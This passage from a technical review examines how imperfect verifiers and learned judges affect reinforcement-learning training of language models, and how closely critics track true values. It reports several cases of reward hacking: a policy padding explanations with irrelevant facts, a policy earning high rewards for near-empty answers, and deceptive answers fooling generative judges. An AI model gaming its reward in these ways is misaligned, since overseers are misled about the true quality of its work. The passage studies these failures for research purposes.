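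The effect of a wrong reference depends on where it came from. If a mistyped reference matches none of the policy's answers, every answer in the group earns 0 and GRPO makes no update. But a reference taken from the policy's own mistakes rewards an answer the policy already tends to give. Those mistakes probably share methods and slips across problems, so the updates can add up, making the reference errors act more like errors that follow a rule.

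Lv and colleagues expected reversing individual rewards to do less harm than reversing whole questions, but another study in the review found the opposite. In that study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

### Judging a verifier before training

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test does not show which errors a policy will exploit. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared language-model judges that scored medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. Agreement with stronger reference models identified very weak judges but did not rank the others reliably. On the medical tasks, a policy trained on one judge scored 0.37, while a policy trained on a second judge, which agreed with the references less, scored 0.46. A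 much cheaper third judge produced a policy that scored 0.45. Policies learn from how a judge ranks answers to the same prompt, which average agreement doesn't measure directly.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, propose measuring ranking directly through *selection error*, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with a tie counting as half an error. In version C, the verifier and a smoothing estimator have the same average error, but when they compare a right answer with a wrong one, the verifier's selection error is 0.05² + ½ × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the smoothing estimator's is 0.

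They tested the measure on a task where a policy had to explain access-control decisions by citing the facts that determined each one, which let a program compute the exact quality of every explanation. Training on that exact score raised quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One degraded verifier did not penalize irrelevant facts and had a selection error of 0.208. The policy trained on it padded its explanations with such facts, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. Random noise only weakened learning, and errors that preserved the ranking did no harm. Repeat runs reproduced the direction of these effects but not the size of the damage.

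Such measurements require some source of truth besides the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors. A verifier could return the same scores in a world where every accepted output is right and in one where some are wrong, so the two records would be indistinguishable. The same limit applies to a value estimator, whose labels come from that record. When an estimator corrects the verifier in version C, it does so because pretraining or a preference for simple functions leads it to group answers by correctness. Moya and colleagues recommend auditing some accepted outputs for correctness. In a test with a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

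### Policies trained on learned judges

Huang and colleagues trained policies on networks that compare an answer with a reference answer. Each network judged only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning one network, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, raised its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 training iterations, the policy trained on this network began to get high rewards for near-empty or meaningless answers. The network's verdicts then diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference judge, and the policy's true performance fell.

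A discriminative network with 3 billion parameters did not fail in this way. Throughout training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's. In a separate test with deliberately deceptive answers, it accepted about 1% or fewer of each kind reported in the main results, while the fine-tuned generative network accepted up to 35%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a misleading answer can steer written reasoning before the verdict, and because training on yes-or-no labels may teach a network to ignore superficial features.

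This result is encouraging for discriminative estimators, but it concerns one such network and one kind of policy. The network also saw the reference answer, which makes its task much easier than that of a reward model without one. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that exploited reward models that score reasoning steps, and in one case accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. A judge also isn't necessarily sound just because no policy exploited it during training. Another network in Huang and colleagues' study accepted over 20% of several kinds of deceptive answer, yet no policy exploited it.

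Modest differences in a reward model's accuracy may have little effect on the policy trained with it. Lv and colleagues stopped training a reward model for open-ended questions at different points to get versions with different accuracies. The policy trained with the 85% accurate version beat the one trained with the 75% accurate version by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons, but the 65% accurate version gave clearly worse results.

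### How closely critics track the true value

A critic would have to be very precise to follow the verifier's individual errors, and measurements suggest that many critics are not. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of critics for mathematical reasoning with the success rate of 256 completions from the same point. At best, about 65% of the predictions were within 0.05 of that rate, and the errors were biased. The critics ranked alternative next steps little better than chance.

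The standard is somewhat strict. When the true value is 0.5, the share of successes in 256 completions has a standard deviation of 0.03, so even a perfect critic would fall outside the margin about one time in nine. But a critic that is off by more than 0.05 in a third of cases can't reliably represent a 5% error rate, let alone the individual errors that make it up.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of a few sampled completions. This produced better policies than the alternatives, up to three times faster. The averages are unbiased estimates of what the verifier will accept, so the baseline includes the verifier's errors, which also remain in the reward.

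Later work has improved critics but has not closed the gap. Li and colleagues' critic became much better than chance at ranking long attempts at the same problem, though ranking long attempts is easier than ranking single steps. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares critics trained to convergence on the same fixed value function, and finds that critics that generate text improve more with model size than discriminative ones. Gonzalez (2026), in *EasyPPO*, traces part of critics' instability to prompts with widely varying rewards, which can dominate an update. Giving those prompts less weight, together with other changes, improved the best validation scores over ordinary PPO by 2.28% in mathematics and 14.89% in programming. Arbitrary verifier errors add to this variation, so they can slow the training of a policy that uses a critic as its baseline, even when the policy learns nothing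 from the errors.
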